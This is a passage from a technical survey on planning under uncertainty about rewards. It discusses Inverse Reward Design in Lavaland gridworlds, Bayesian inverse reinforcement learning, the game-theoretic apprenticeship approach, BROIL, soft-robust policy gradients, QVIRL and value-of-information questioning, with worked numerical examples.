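This turns the problem into the maximum-entropy model that Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi drivers, in which a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward. The robot works out what it would do on the training map under the proxy, then reasons as if Alice had demonstrated that behavior β times, where β is larger the more it trusts her. In the grass example, this gives a posterior of 0.88, close to the exact 0.89.

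Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant to a feature everywhere on the training map changes neither the exact posterior nor the path-based version. The inference therefore doesn't need a reference point, but the cautious planner that uses its results does.

### A training map without lava

Lava may also be either harmless or costly, again with even odds. The training map contains no lava, so every path has a lava count of zero. The lava weight therefore drops out of w · φ̃ and every term in Z(w).

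| Grass | Lava | Prior | Probability of Alice's proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Harmless | Costly | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Costly | Harmless | 0.25 | 0.9997 | 0.45 |
| Costly | Costly | 0.25 | 0.9997 | 0.45 |

The probability that lava has negative reward is still 0.5. It would be 0.5 even if Alice's proxy had given a bonus of 50 for lava, since the robot would have taken the same route in training. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety*, a report on the conference where the method appeared, describes the agent as treating lava-avoiding, lava-indifferent and lava-seeking rewards as equally likely, which is correct only if the prior made them equally likely. A reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper asked what to do about the prior, which alone determines the robot's beliefs about lava's reward.

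The method also discards good information. If Alice deliberately writes a penalty of 100 for lava but leaves lava off the training map because it would destroy the robot, IRD ignores the penalty. Its assumption that she only cared about behavior in training is wrong in this case.

Including a feature on the map doesn't fully determine its weight either. On the grass map, any penalty above 2 per cell makes the detour better, so penalties of 10 and 100 are almost equally compatible with what Alice wrote. If the prior allows 100, a worst-case planner will still use a penalty close to 100 on a new map, where the detour around the grass might be 150 steps.

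*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the same gap with a program that buys plane tickets. Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first penalizes only price, and the program chooses a $6 flight with a layover. She then adds a penalty for stops and gets the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. But she forgot to penalize overnight flights, and the program later buys one. IRD can infer from her final proxy reward that the nonstop flight was the best on offer, but not how she would rank the rest.

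In their simulations, Mindermann and colleagues used a list of 10,000 reward functions, short enough to compute the IRD posterior exactly. A version of IRD that asked the designer to choose from small sets of reward functions did better than the original in new environments after as few as five questions, so the original's remaining uncertainty did not come only from approximation. They add that even their version cannot infer the weight of a feature that never occurs in training.

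### The four Lavaland conditions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a family of gridworlds with four types of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. They generated maps at random, favoring layouts in which neighboring cells match. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

| Condition | What the robot senses | Where the proxy comes from | What changes in the test |
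|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator for each terrain type, including lava | Weights drawn at random | Lava appears for the first time |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors with three indicators each, which agree in training | Weights drawn at random | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other |
| Hidden terrain, raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depends on the terrain | Linear regression on 1,000 sampled cells of dirt, grass and target | Lava cells have a new distribution |
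| Hidden terrain, classifier | The output of a classifier that only knows dirt, grass and target | Intended rewards used as weights on the classifier's outputs | The classifier has to put lava into one of its three classes |

In the hidden-terrain conditions, the intended rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The designer had forgotten that lava might exist.

The reward-hacking condition shows that IRD can produce uncertainty about a feature that was present in training. The two sensors always agreed in training, so a reward function that relies on the first leads to the same behavior there as one that relies on the second, and the posterior includes both. If only one sensor reads a lava cell as a target, the cell counts as a target under some of these reward functions and as grass under others. A real target counts as a target under all of them, so a planner that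 plans for the worst case heads for the real target.

With raw observations, the robot has no lava indicator, so its uncertainty is spread over 50 weights. Behavior on the training map shows only how dirt, grass and target cells compare, which leaves many combinations of weights possible. Candidate rewards that agree about these three terrains can disagree about lava, whose 50 numbers follow a different pattern. In effect, the robot uses disagreement among its candidate rewards to detect cells unlike those in training.

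### How often the robot entered lava

The experiment compared a robot that maximized the proxy literally with robots that used IRD and planned for the worst case, one for each approximation of Z. It measured the share of runs in which the robot entered at least one lava cell.

IRD reduced this share in both indicator conditions. The results with raw observations were similar, so the robot could avoid lava without a feature for it. The classifier condition was much harder for every method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the shares only in a bar chart, and the text omits the number of runs. The chart's axis runs to 0.4 for the indicator conditions and to 0.8 for hidden terrain. For comparison, if each cell independently had a 5% chance of being lava, a path across ten cells would touch lava 40% of the time.

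The classifier made things worse for the literal robot because a single mistake can be enough to lead it into lava. If a map has 20 lava cells and the classifier mistakes each for a target with probability 0.1, there is an 88% chance of at least one false target, and the robot seeks targets. The classifier also hurt IRD, because the inference used only the classifier's output. Every candidate reward function scores a lava cell labeled as a target almost the same as a real target, so the candidates disagree little about it and the cautious planner has little reason to avoid it. For a robot built this way, the information its perception system discards is a bigger concern than the choice between decision rules.

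The comparison has two weaknesses. The literal robot is easy to beat in the indicator conditions, because its proxy weights were random and gave it no systematic tendency to avoid lava. The IRD robots also differed from it in two ways, using a posterior and planning for the worst case, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. It would have helped to include a robot that used the IRD posterior with the mean rule, and another that avoided any cell with features it had never met in training. In the side-effects condition, the second robot would presumably have avoided lava as well as the IRD robots did.

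The experiment also doesn't measure how much longer the robot's routes became when it avoided lava, or how often it reached the target. By its count of lava cells entered, a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. The experiment is still good evidence that IRD can recognize unfamiliar terrain in a small gridworld, including terrain for which it has no label.

Another reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper called the gridworlds "simple toy MDPs", suitable for illustration, and wanted to see a real problem with a reward obtained from a person. The researchers mention that their method must solve planning problems during inference, which limits the size of the environments it can handle.

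### Worst cases and reference points in practice

Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared six cautious planners on the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions. Each planner looked for the worst candidate either at each step or over the whole path, and measured rewards relative to the initial state, the average feature counts from training, or the log of the total over all paths.

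Whether the planner considered the worst case at each step or over a whole path made the biggest difference, and planning for it at each step was "substantially more robust". The suspected cause is that a limited set of posterior samples often contains no single reward function that gives every terrain type a low reward.

This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. The per-step method is more cautious by construction, so it could touch less lava even with a perfect posterior. The main experiment counted only touching lava against a planner. Repeating the comparison with many more samples would help to decide between these explanations. The gap should shrink if it came from sampling, and some of it should remain if it came from the extra caution.

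Among the reference points, the training feature counts did best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which usually allowed the robot to find a test path resembling one from training. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation and leave that question for later work.

A small calculation makes their explanation easier to believe. Suppose the average training cell is 70% dirt and 30% grass. Measured from this average, the value of a dirt cell is

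w_dirt − (0.7 w_dirt + 0.3 w_grass) = 0.3 (w_dirt − w_grass)

The value of a dirt or grass cell, measured this way, depends only on the difference between the dirt and grass weights, which the designer's proxy provides evidence about. The value of a lava cell still depends on the unknown lava weight. Lava therefore stands out from the familiar cells, whose values are small and fairly certain. This advantage would be smaller on a test map with little dirt or grass, because the robot would have few familiar cells to prefer.

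The same two conditions were used to choose the planner and to evaluate it, so the main results for those conditions may somewhat overstate its performance. The hidden-terrain conditions were not used to choose the planner.

### The pot of gold

The main objection, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise themselves, is that this kind of robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They propose also using the posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions, which they expect to be essential but did not try in this paper.

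How serious the objection is depends on how often unfamiliar terrain is harmful. On the two-route grid, a strip of unfamiliar terrain could be either lava, which adds −10 per cell, or gold, which adds +10. The detour returns −10 in both cases, while the short route returns −26 over lava and +14 over gold. If a share q of such strips is lava, the short route returns 14 − 40q on average, which is worse than the detour only if q is above 0.6. In Lavaland, every unfamiliar cell was harmful (q = 1), so the experiment could not penalize a robot for missing something good.

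*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) measured some of this loss in 12-by-12 gridworlds with walls and goals, updating the posterior with simulated answers to questions about reward functions. It compared four cautious planners with one that followed the mean rule. Two of the cautious planners took the lowest reward in each state among 10 or 100 samples, as in the per-step method. The other two subtracted the variance of each state's reward, multiplied by 1 or by 100, from its mean. The outcome measures were regret under the true reward function and the variance of the return across the posterior.

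Subtracting the variance with a coefficient of 1 gave the best combination of low regret and low variance among the cautious planners. This planner's returns were consistently more certain than the mean rule's. But while the posterior was still wide, which is when Liampas intended caution to help, it also took very safe routes with much lower true reward. Its regret fell abruptly only when the posterior was nearly certain and the mean rule had also become optimal. In the example maps for the two more extreme settings, the worst of 100 samples and a coefficient of 100, the robot stayed close to its starting point.

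Liampas uses the term "blindness to success" for a planner that penalizes uncertainty so heavily that it ignores its goal. In an extreme case, it might even prefer a guaranteed harm. With a coefficient of 1 on the variance, a state with a certain reward of −5 scores better than one with a mean of +3 and a variance of 9, which scores −6.

The loss in average reward is unsurprising, because no plan has a higher expected true reward than the mean rule's if the true reward function is a random draw from the robot's posterior. A cautious planner can have lower average regret only if the posterior is wrong in a way that makes caution useful, as when the prior is the same for lava and gold but the world contains only lava. The two experiments are therefore consistent, since Lavaland measured protection against one type of disaster that the prior did not account for, while Liampas measured average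 performance.

Details of the implementation also affect how cautious these planners are. A planner that uses the lowest of a set of reward samples becomes more cautious as the set grows. For a normally distributed reward, the lowest of 10 draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 draws is 2.5 below. Adding up the variance of each state understates the risk of long crossings, because it treats cells that share a weight as independent.

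In another of Liampas's experiments, every new batch of maps introduced features that earlier maps lacked. While the robot was very uncertain about its reward function, the cautious planner's return had almost half the variance of the mean rule's. The robot needed about 40 updates to reach optimal performance, compared with at most 30 when all features were available from the start. Those updates came from answers to questions, which supports the view that caution is most useful temporarily.

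### Separate rewards for separate environments

*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) later placed IRD in a wider argument about incomplete objectives. It gives general conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete description of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses. One proposed remedy is to let the person keep changing the incentives. A designer who writes a new reward function for each new environment does something like this, and IRD offers a way to combine those functions.

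Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, developed this approach. Designers usually look for one reward function that works in all their training environments, and a change that fixes one environment often spoils another. Ratner and colleagues let them write a separate proxy for each. The robot treats every proxy as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the likelihoods:

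P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w) × … × P(w̃_N | w)

Each likelihood comes from the IRD model for one environment. If a feature is absent from a map, that map's likelihood does not depend on the feature's weight, but another map's likelihood still can. If Alice also designs a reward for a map with lava where the grass was, and her proxy again leads to the long route, the posterior probability that the true reward penalizes lava rises from 0.5 to 0.89, while the certainty about grass stays the same.

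Ratner and colleagues recruited people online to compare designing rewards for environments one at a time with designing for all of them together. In a gridworld study, 30 participants used sliders to adjust the weights for five environments. In a second study, 60 participants set four weights for a robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person, a vase and a table. Across both studies, designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. In the gridworld study, participants gave the separate method an average rating of 5.49 for speed and ease of use, compared with 2.35 for designing for all environments together.

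These results also help answer a question that Lavaland left open, which is whether IRD helps without cautious planning. Ratner and colleagues planned with the posterior mean, so any improvement came from the inference. When they also applied the IRD model to the jointly designed reward functions, regret was lower than when they used those functions literally, though separate design still did better. IRD can therefore be useful to a planner that uses the posterior mean, provided that the training environments contain evidence about the features that matter.

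Follow-up studies in gridworlds varied the training environments. Separate design worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types per environment, the trade-offs were easy under either method, and with all five, the designer had to consider all the terrain types at once even with separate design. Separate design saved a significant amount of time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although its regret was lower overall.

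Ratner and colleagues also looked at how many reward functions would have produced the desired path. When many would, participants finished faster, but the results were worse on new maps. If almost any penalty for grass gives the right route, a map is easy to design for but provides little information about the penalty. Training maps where the choice between routes is close are therefore more useful for reducing a robot's uncertainty.

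The studies made the task easier than usual because participants saw the path the robot was supposed to take and only had to reproduce it. In the first gridworld study, participants always did the separate designs first, which probably put that method at a slight disadvantage.

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the designer's mistakes in different environments are independent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed this kind of assumption as a limitation of IRD and wanted to model systematic errors. Separate design makes the limitation more serious. Suppose Alice doesn't mind grass but habitually gives it a large penalty. With the numbers used above, the model assigns a probability of 0.12 to one such mistake and about 0.00002 to five in a row. After five environments, the robot would be almost certain that Alice dislikes grass, and a cautious planner would have almost no uncertainty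 to take into account.

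## Experiments with rewards inferred from demonstrations

A person who can't write down a good reward function may still be able to show a robot what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards that would explain such demonstrations. Its Bayesian form produces a posterior over candidate rewards, much as Inverse Reward Design does from a designer's proxy reward function. A planner can apply any decision rule to that posterior, and the choice of rule matters most where the robot must cross or avoid ground that the demonstrator never visited.

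### The noisy-expert likelihood

The method dates from 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed treating each of an expert's actions as evidence about the reward. Their model uses Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. If w holds the true weights, the probability that the expert takes action a in state s is

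P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, b)), summed over all actions b

The expert can make mistakes, but the more reward a mistake loses, the less likely the expert is to make it. β measures how reliable the expert is. The probability of a demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert follows one policy and doesn't explore.

Suppose the robot on the two-route grid watches its owner walk the long route. To keep the calculation short, treat the choice of route as a single action and let β be 0.5. The likelihoods are then the same as in Alice's grass example, 0.9997 if the strip is costly and 0.12 if it is harmless, so the posterior probability of "costly" rises from 0.1 to 0.48. A second walk along the same route raises it to 0.89. If the owner had instead walked across the strip once, the probability would have fallen from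 0.1 to 0.00004.

These figures depend heavily on β. At β = 0.1, one detour raises the probability only to 0.19, and at β = 5 it makes the robot practically certain. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) trained their method in gridworlds with wrong values of β. With few demonstrations, the method predicted the expert's best action more confidently when it assumed the expert was less reliable than it really was. With more data the advantage shrank, but a slight underestimate of β still did less harm than an overestimate.

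The posterior describes a fixed reward that the robot doesn't know. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) instead infer rewards that vary randomly from visit to visit, like the ferry fare.

Each candidate reward has its own Q*, and finding it means solving a planning problem. The sampler of Ramachandran and Amir takes small steps through the space of rewards and carries the current optimal policy along, since a small step usually changes that policy only slightly. The sampler ValueWalk, from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), avoids most of the planning by sampling Q-values instead. Going from Q-values to rewards takes one subtraction:

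r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × the expected value of the best Q* in the next state

Ramachandran and Amir then applied the mean rule by planning for the posterior mean reward, and proved that this also minimizes the expected shortfall from the true optimum from any starting state. They state the theorem for other ways of combining the shortfalls from different starting states too, but their proof works only for a plain sum. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, this approach lost less return than an earlier algorithm that selects a single reward function.

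### What demonstrations leave open

Even a complete record of an expert's behavior can fit very different rewards. In an example from Ramachandran and Amir, an expert keeps returning to one state. The next move from there leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3, so the expert may value any of the three states.

A short record of demonstrations leaves more reward weights plausible than a long one. As with the grass on Alice's training map, an expert's detour around a type of terrain mostly rules out small penalties for it. If a type of terrain is far from any route the expert had reason to consider, the demonstrations leave the prior over its penalty unchanged.

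Ellis, Wigness and colleagues tested such a case in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021), using a simulated ground robot in a 3-D village of grass, asphalt and mud. A person drove the robot almost entirely on asphalt, in a part of the village without mud. The team gave the learning program 64 possible reward functions, in which each of the three weights could be −2, −1, 0 or 1. They ran it with a uniform prior and with a prior that encoded a preference among terrains. They compared both with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the method from the taxi study, which returns one estimate of the weights.

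The single estimate left mud at its initial weight of 0 because no demonstration contained mud. Grass had a weight of −0.304, so the robot using this estimate preferred mud to grass. The Bayesian versions gave mud weights of −0.687 and −1.253, in both cases lower than grass. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Scenario | Time in mud: uniform prior | Informed prior | Single estimate | Path length: uniform prior | Informed prior | Single estimate |
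|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 6% | 31% | 336 | 343 | 327 |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 436 | 431 | 267 |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 455 | 493 | 465 |

With either prior, the robot avoided mud completely in two of the three scenarios. In scenario 2, avoiding mud made its path more than 60% longer. In scenario 3, the robot with the uniform prior stayed out of the mud and still took a slightly shorter path than the robot with the single estimate.

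Risk aversion played no part in these results, despite the paper's title. Ellis and colleagues' program scores how flat the distribution over each weight is, with 1 being completely flat. If the score is 0.99 or above, the program cautiously uses the lowest possible weight. Otherwise, it uses the posterior mean. The distribution over mud's weight scored 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one, so the robot used posterior means throughout.

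With the uniform prior, the results depended heavily on the list of allowed weights. The values from −2 to 1 average −0.5, so a terrain without evidence started with a penalty. If the list had run from −1 to 2, unseen mud would have started with a bonus. The study is good evidence for keeping a posterior with a sensible prior instead of a single estimate, but it provides no evidence about cautious decision rules.

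The cautious rule might even have done harm. Ellis and colleagues note that with a threshold of 0.95 and the uniform prior, the program would have given both grass and mud a weight of −2. The robot would then have had no reason to choose grass over mud.

### Doing at least as well as the expert

An older approach needs no posterior. Abbeel and Ng's method of 2004 matches the expert's feature counts, which guarantees nearly the expert's return whatever the weights are. An apprentice that matches a bad driver, however, drives just as badly. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed this ceiling by treating the problem as a game. The apprentice chooses a policy, possibly at random from several, and an adversary chooses the weights that make it look worst in comparison with the expert. With f for the apprentice's feature counts and f_E for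 the expert's, the value of the game is

v = max over policies of min over w of (w · f − w · f_E)

The weights must be at least zero and add up to 1, so the designer has to know whether each feature is good or bad, though not how much it counts.

The value v is never negative, so the apprentice has a policy that matches or beats the expert under every allowed set of weights. This follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, which implies that v stays the same if the adversary has to choose the weights first. The apprentice could then use the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the expert. To find a policy that approximately achieves v, Syed and Schapire plan for one set of weights, shift weight toward the features on which the plan does badly compared with the expert, and repeat. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

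They tested this in a simple driving game with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove fast and was indifferent to collisions, averaging 1.1 per second. The apprentice drove just as fast but averaged 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, averaging 2.23 collisions and 8 departures per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced those figures exactly, while the new method's apprentice drove at medium speed with no collisions or departures. Without an expert, the new method becomes plain maximin, and its apprentice again drove at medium speed with no collisions or departures.

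The improvement comes entirely from knowing which features are good. If the designer is unsure, Syed and Schapire recommend including each feature twice, once with its sign reversed. The adversary can then penalize a departure from the expert in either direction, so v falls to zero and the apprentice goes back to imitating the expert.

On the two-route grid, the apprentice imitates even when it knows that steps and unknown cells are both bad. The short route takes fewer steps, but the long route avoids the strip of unknown cells. If the owner takes the long route, the adversary puts all the weight on unknown cells, so any chance of crossing the strip counts as a loss. If the owner takes the short route, the adversary puts all the weight on steps. The apprentice copies whichever route it saw because the method doesn't account for how plausible the adversary's weights are. Brown and colleagues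 object to this feature of worst-case methods because the adversary's reward may completely contradict the demonstrations.

### A shortcut through red

In Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL, 2020), Brown and colleagues replaced the adversary with a posterior and used linear programming to optimize the soft-robust mix of mean and CVaR. Their first experiment used only a prior. A factory machine ages through four states, and in each one the planner can replace its parts or do nothing. Replacement has a roughly known cost. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and the possible expense grows as the machine ages.

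With 2,000 rewards drawn from this prior, the policy optimized for the mean never replaced any parts. The policy optimized for CVaR over the worst 1% always replaced parts in the oldest state and sometimes did so in the two states before it. Policies optimized for mixtures of the two objectives fell in between, and giving up a little average return greatly improved returns in the tail. The worst 1% contains only 20 of the 2,000 samples, so the exact replacement probabilities depend on few samples.

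The second experiment used a small grid of white and red cells, each colour with an unknown penalty, and an exit in the bottom right corner. The single demonstration reached the exit through white cells only. It contained no actions in the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out leads through red. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from the posterior and planned for the worst 5%.

The mean rule took the shortcut. The robust version, which applies CVaR to the return, also crossed a red cell, at the far right. The regret version, which applies CVaR to the return minus the demonstrator's, avoided red cells completely and took a shortcut only as the objective put more weight on the mean.

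A planner guarding against bad cases can still cross the suspicious terrain because white cells might carry large penalties too. Suppose a shortcut crosses two white cells and one red, a detour crosses five white cells, and the demonstration also crossed five white cells. The table compares two candidates, ignoring discounting.

| | White −0.6, red −0.8 | White −0.1, red −1.0 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
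| Shortcut, return | −2.0 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Detour, return | −3.0 | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| Shortcut, minus the demonstrator's return | +1.0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Detour, minus the demonstrator's return | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detour does worst if white cells carry a large penalty, because the penalty adds up over its long white path. Once the planner subtracts the demonstrator's return, only the possible extra penalty for red cells remains.

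A worst-case planner's choice of the shortcut also depends on how the weights are scaled. Brown and colleagues scale every sampled weight vector to length one, so a candidate with a mild penalty for red must have a strong one for white. If we instead scale the two candidates so that a white cell always has a reward of −1, a red cell has a reward of −1.3 in one and −10 in the other. The shortcut then returns −3.3 or −12 and the detour returns −5 in both cases, so the planner takes the detour without any reference to the demonstrator. A designer who knows the penalty for an ordinary step should use it to set the scale.

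Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and with a later, linear-programming version of the game-theoretic approach. The linear-programming method also avoided red, but it moved so randomly in trying to match the demonstrator's feature counts that it didn't always reach the exit quickly. Like BROIL, it wasn't told which features were good, and Syed and Schapire's analysis predicts imitation in that case. The regret version of BROIL beat both methods on average return and on tail performance. But the researchers scored every policy on the posterior rather than under a true reward, and only BROIL optimized for that posterior. The result confirms that the optimization works, but the experiment didn't test whether the behavior would have suited the demonstrator.

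### Continuous movement and unknown dynamics

BROIL's linear program requires a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed and colleagues removed both requirements in 2021 with a policy gradient, which adjusts the parameters of a policy in small steps after trying it out. Their program runs the current policy, scores the same trips under every candidate reward and finds which candidates fall in the worst share q. The next adjustment then counts candidate i with the weight

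pᵢ × (λ + (1 − λ)/q if candidate i is in the worst share, or λ if it is not)

With λ = 0.5 and q = 0.1, a candidate in the tail counts eleven times as much as an equally probable one outside it. Scoring trips under many rewards takes extra computation but no extra trips.

One test was a continuous version of the two-route grid. A point-shaped robot had to reach a goal and could either cross the gray terrain in its way or go around it. Gray terrain had a 70% chance of carrying a bonus of 40 or 50, a 20% chance of making no difference, a 5% chance of a penalty of 40 and a 5% chance of a penalty of 500, which averages to a bonus of 5. At high λ the robot went straight through, at λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the gray areas, and at low λ it took a longer path that avoided them almost entirely.

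At λ = 0, however, the policy did worse than the one trained at λ = 0.2 on both average return and CVaR, even though it was trained for CVaR alone. Javed and colleagues suspect that this happened because candidates enter and leave the tail abruptly. They obtained similar results with a smooth measure of risk, so this may not be the whole explanation. In practice, putting a little weight on the mean can also improve the worst cases.

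They then inferred rewards from a person's preferences between pairs of demonstrations. They compared their method with others, including Bayesian REX, which plans for the posterior mean. Their method also used Bayesian REX to infer its posterior, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of the decision rule.

| Task | Measure | Posterior mean | Soft-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting trash | Pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
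| Collecting trash | Steps in the forbidden gray area | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Robot arm | Steps in a region never demonstrated | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Robot arm | Steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |

In the trash task, three preferences left it unclear whether the person liked the trash collection or the white area where it took place. The mean reward gave about equal weight to both, so the robot had little incentive to collect trash. Many candidate reward functions gave the white area a negative weight, which made waiting there risky, so the soft-robust robot collected more trash. Caution made the robot more active in this task, whereas it can also keep a robot near its starting point.

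In the arm task, the demonstrations contained no information about the unknown region, and its weight ranged from −1 to 1 across the posterior. The mean weight was positive, so the arm that optimized the mean often entered the region. Under a symmetric prior the true mean would be zero, which suggests that sampling error determined this behavior. The soft-robust arm stayed out of the region and spent at least as much time at the target. These differences are noisy, though, because each method had three training runs and results varied widely between episodes.

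In the Atari game *Boxing*, where the score is hits landed minus hits taken, the soft-robust agent scored 23.9 and no alternative scored more than 1.7. Javed and colleagues used a λ of 0.15 in the arm task. For *Boxing* and the trash task, they report results for the best λ, 0.3 in one and 0.8 in the other. A user who doesn't know the true reward can't choose λ this way, so these results probably overstate what such a user would get.

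### Mean and CVaR policies on random grids

In an August 2026 paper, Bajgar and colleagues tested caution under better-controlled conditions. Their method, QVIRL, trains a model to approximate the posterior over Q-values with a normal distribution. This is much faster than sampling and works on problems as large as Atari games.

They illustrate it with a small grid in which the robot knows the reward of every tile but one. From the bottom right cell, the robot can cut through this tile to the goal or go around it. The prior for the tile's reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10, and the robot has seen one demonstration, which fits either choice. Under the posterior mean, crossing scores 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so the robot crosses. If the planner subtracts two standard deviations from each reward, crossing scores 2.7 and the robot goes around. A penalty of a little over one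 standard deviation would be enough to make it go around.

A broader test used 100 random grids of 8 by 8 cells. Each cell had its own reward, drawn from a normal distribution. Some cells ended the trip, and one move in ten was replaced by a random one. The robot received the correct β and five demonstrations of at most five steps each, which covered at most 25 of the 64 cells. Its prior was the normal distribution used to generate the rewards.

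The researchers planned with the posterior mean and with CVaR over the worst 10%, using three posteriors. ValueWalk sampled from the exact posterior, while QVIRL and AVRIL, an older fast method, approximated it. Results are scaled so that 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the return of the best policy, both under the true reward. A policy can score above 100 under other candidate rewards. The last two columns use ValueWalk's samples, whichever posterior the planner used.

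| Posterior | Planner | True return | Average over the posterior | Worst 10% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk (exact) | Mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk (exact) | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| None (best policy for the true reward) | – | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

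With the exact posterior, cautious planning improved the worst 10% by 2.2 points and lowered the average by 4.4, while the true return was practically the same. The 2.2-point gain is smaller than the standard errors of the two scores, 2.8 and 2.3. Both planners faced the same 100 grids, so the uncertainty in the difference between them may be smaller than these errors, but Bajgar and colleagues don't report it.

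With these scores, the CVaR policy beats the mean policy on the soft-robust objective only if λ is below one third, that is, if the designer gives the tail more than twice the weight of the average.

With QVIRL's approximate posterior, the CVaR policy gained 0.7 points in the worst 10% but lost 16.8 on average and 3.9 in true return, so a designer would have to put about 96% of the weight on the tail to prefer it. Bajgar and colleagues infer that QVIRL represents the tail less accurately than the mean. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of cells, so its uncertainty about single cells was well calibrated. But the return of a path also depends on whether several cells are bad under the same candidate, which intervals for single cells don't test.

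By contrast, AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of cells, and planning with its posterior mean did worse than moving at random. Switching to CVaR raised the true return by 59 points. Bajgar and colleagues write that CVaR lowered the mean return for all methods, but with AVRIL's posterior it rose from 5.4 to 27.1. CVaR therefore helped most where the posterior was worst, but a better posterior helped more, since QVIRL with the mean rule got almost twice the true return of AVRIL with CVaR.

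The best policy for the true reward scores only −4.1 in the worst 10% of the posterior. It goes straight through cells that no demonstration covered, which many candidate reward functions penalize. A policy can therefore have a low CVaR just because it relies on information the robot doesn't have.

Even with the exact posterior, both planners had expected returns of about 110 points but actual returns of about 75. The scaling of the returns may explain part of this gap. Another likely cause is that the researchers made the 10% of cells with the highest rewards end the trip. The prior didn't include this rule, so the robot would overestimate the rewards of cells where it could stay. CVaR gave no visible protection against this error.

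The design of the grids also limited how much risk a cautious planner could remove, because every cell had an independent reward. There is more risk to remove when many cells share one unknown weight, as on the two-route grid.

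## Planning when the agent can ask about the reward

The planners so far mostly had to choose a route using the information they already had about the weights. In practice, the owner of the garden is often close enough to ask. The agent then has to weigh the drawbacks of asking, including the time it takes the owner to answer, against the mistakes an answer might prevent.

### The reward as a hidden state

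A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent can't see the whole state. The agent acts on its belief, a probability distribution over the hidden part of the state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation. Unknown weights fit this model if we count them as part of the state. On the two-route grid, a full state is a pair such as "start cell, costly strip". Moves change the cell, the weights never change, and an answer from the owner changes only the belief.

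Asking is one more action in such a model, so the plan itself determines when to ask. Let V(b) be the best average return for an agent that has belief b and must act without further questions. A question q that costs c(q) then has the value of information

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | b, q) · V(b_y) − V(b) − c(q), summed over all answers y

where b_y is the belief after answer y. *Value of Information* (2026) turns this formula into a procedure for assistants built on language models. The assistant asks the question with the highest VoI, updates its belief, and repeats until no question has a positive VoI or its budget of questions runs out.

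An agent that looks only one question ahead can stop asking too soon. Suppose the short route crosses one cell of terrain A and one of terrain B, and each terrain independently has an even chance of carrying an extra penalty of 10. If the agent learns that A is harmless, the short route still averages −11 because of B, so the agent takes the detour for −10. Neither question can change the route on its own, so each has a value of zero. With both answers, the agent would find both terrains harmless a quarter of the time and save 4 steps, for an average gain of 1. An exact POMDP planner would find the value of asking both questions, but exact planning is feasible only for small problems.

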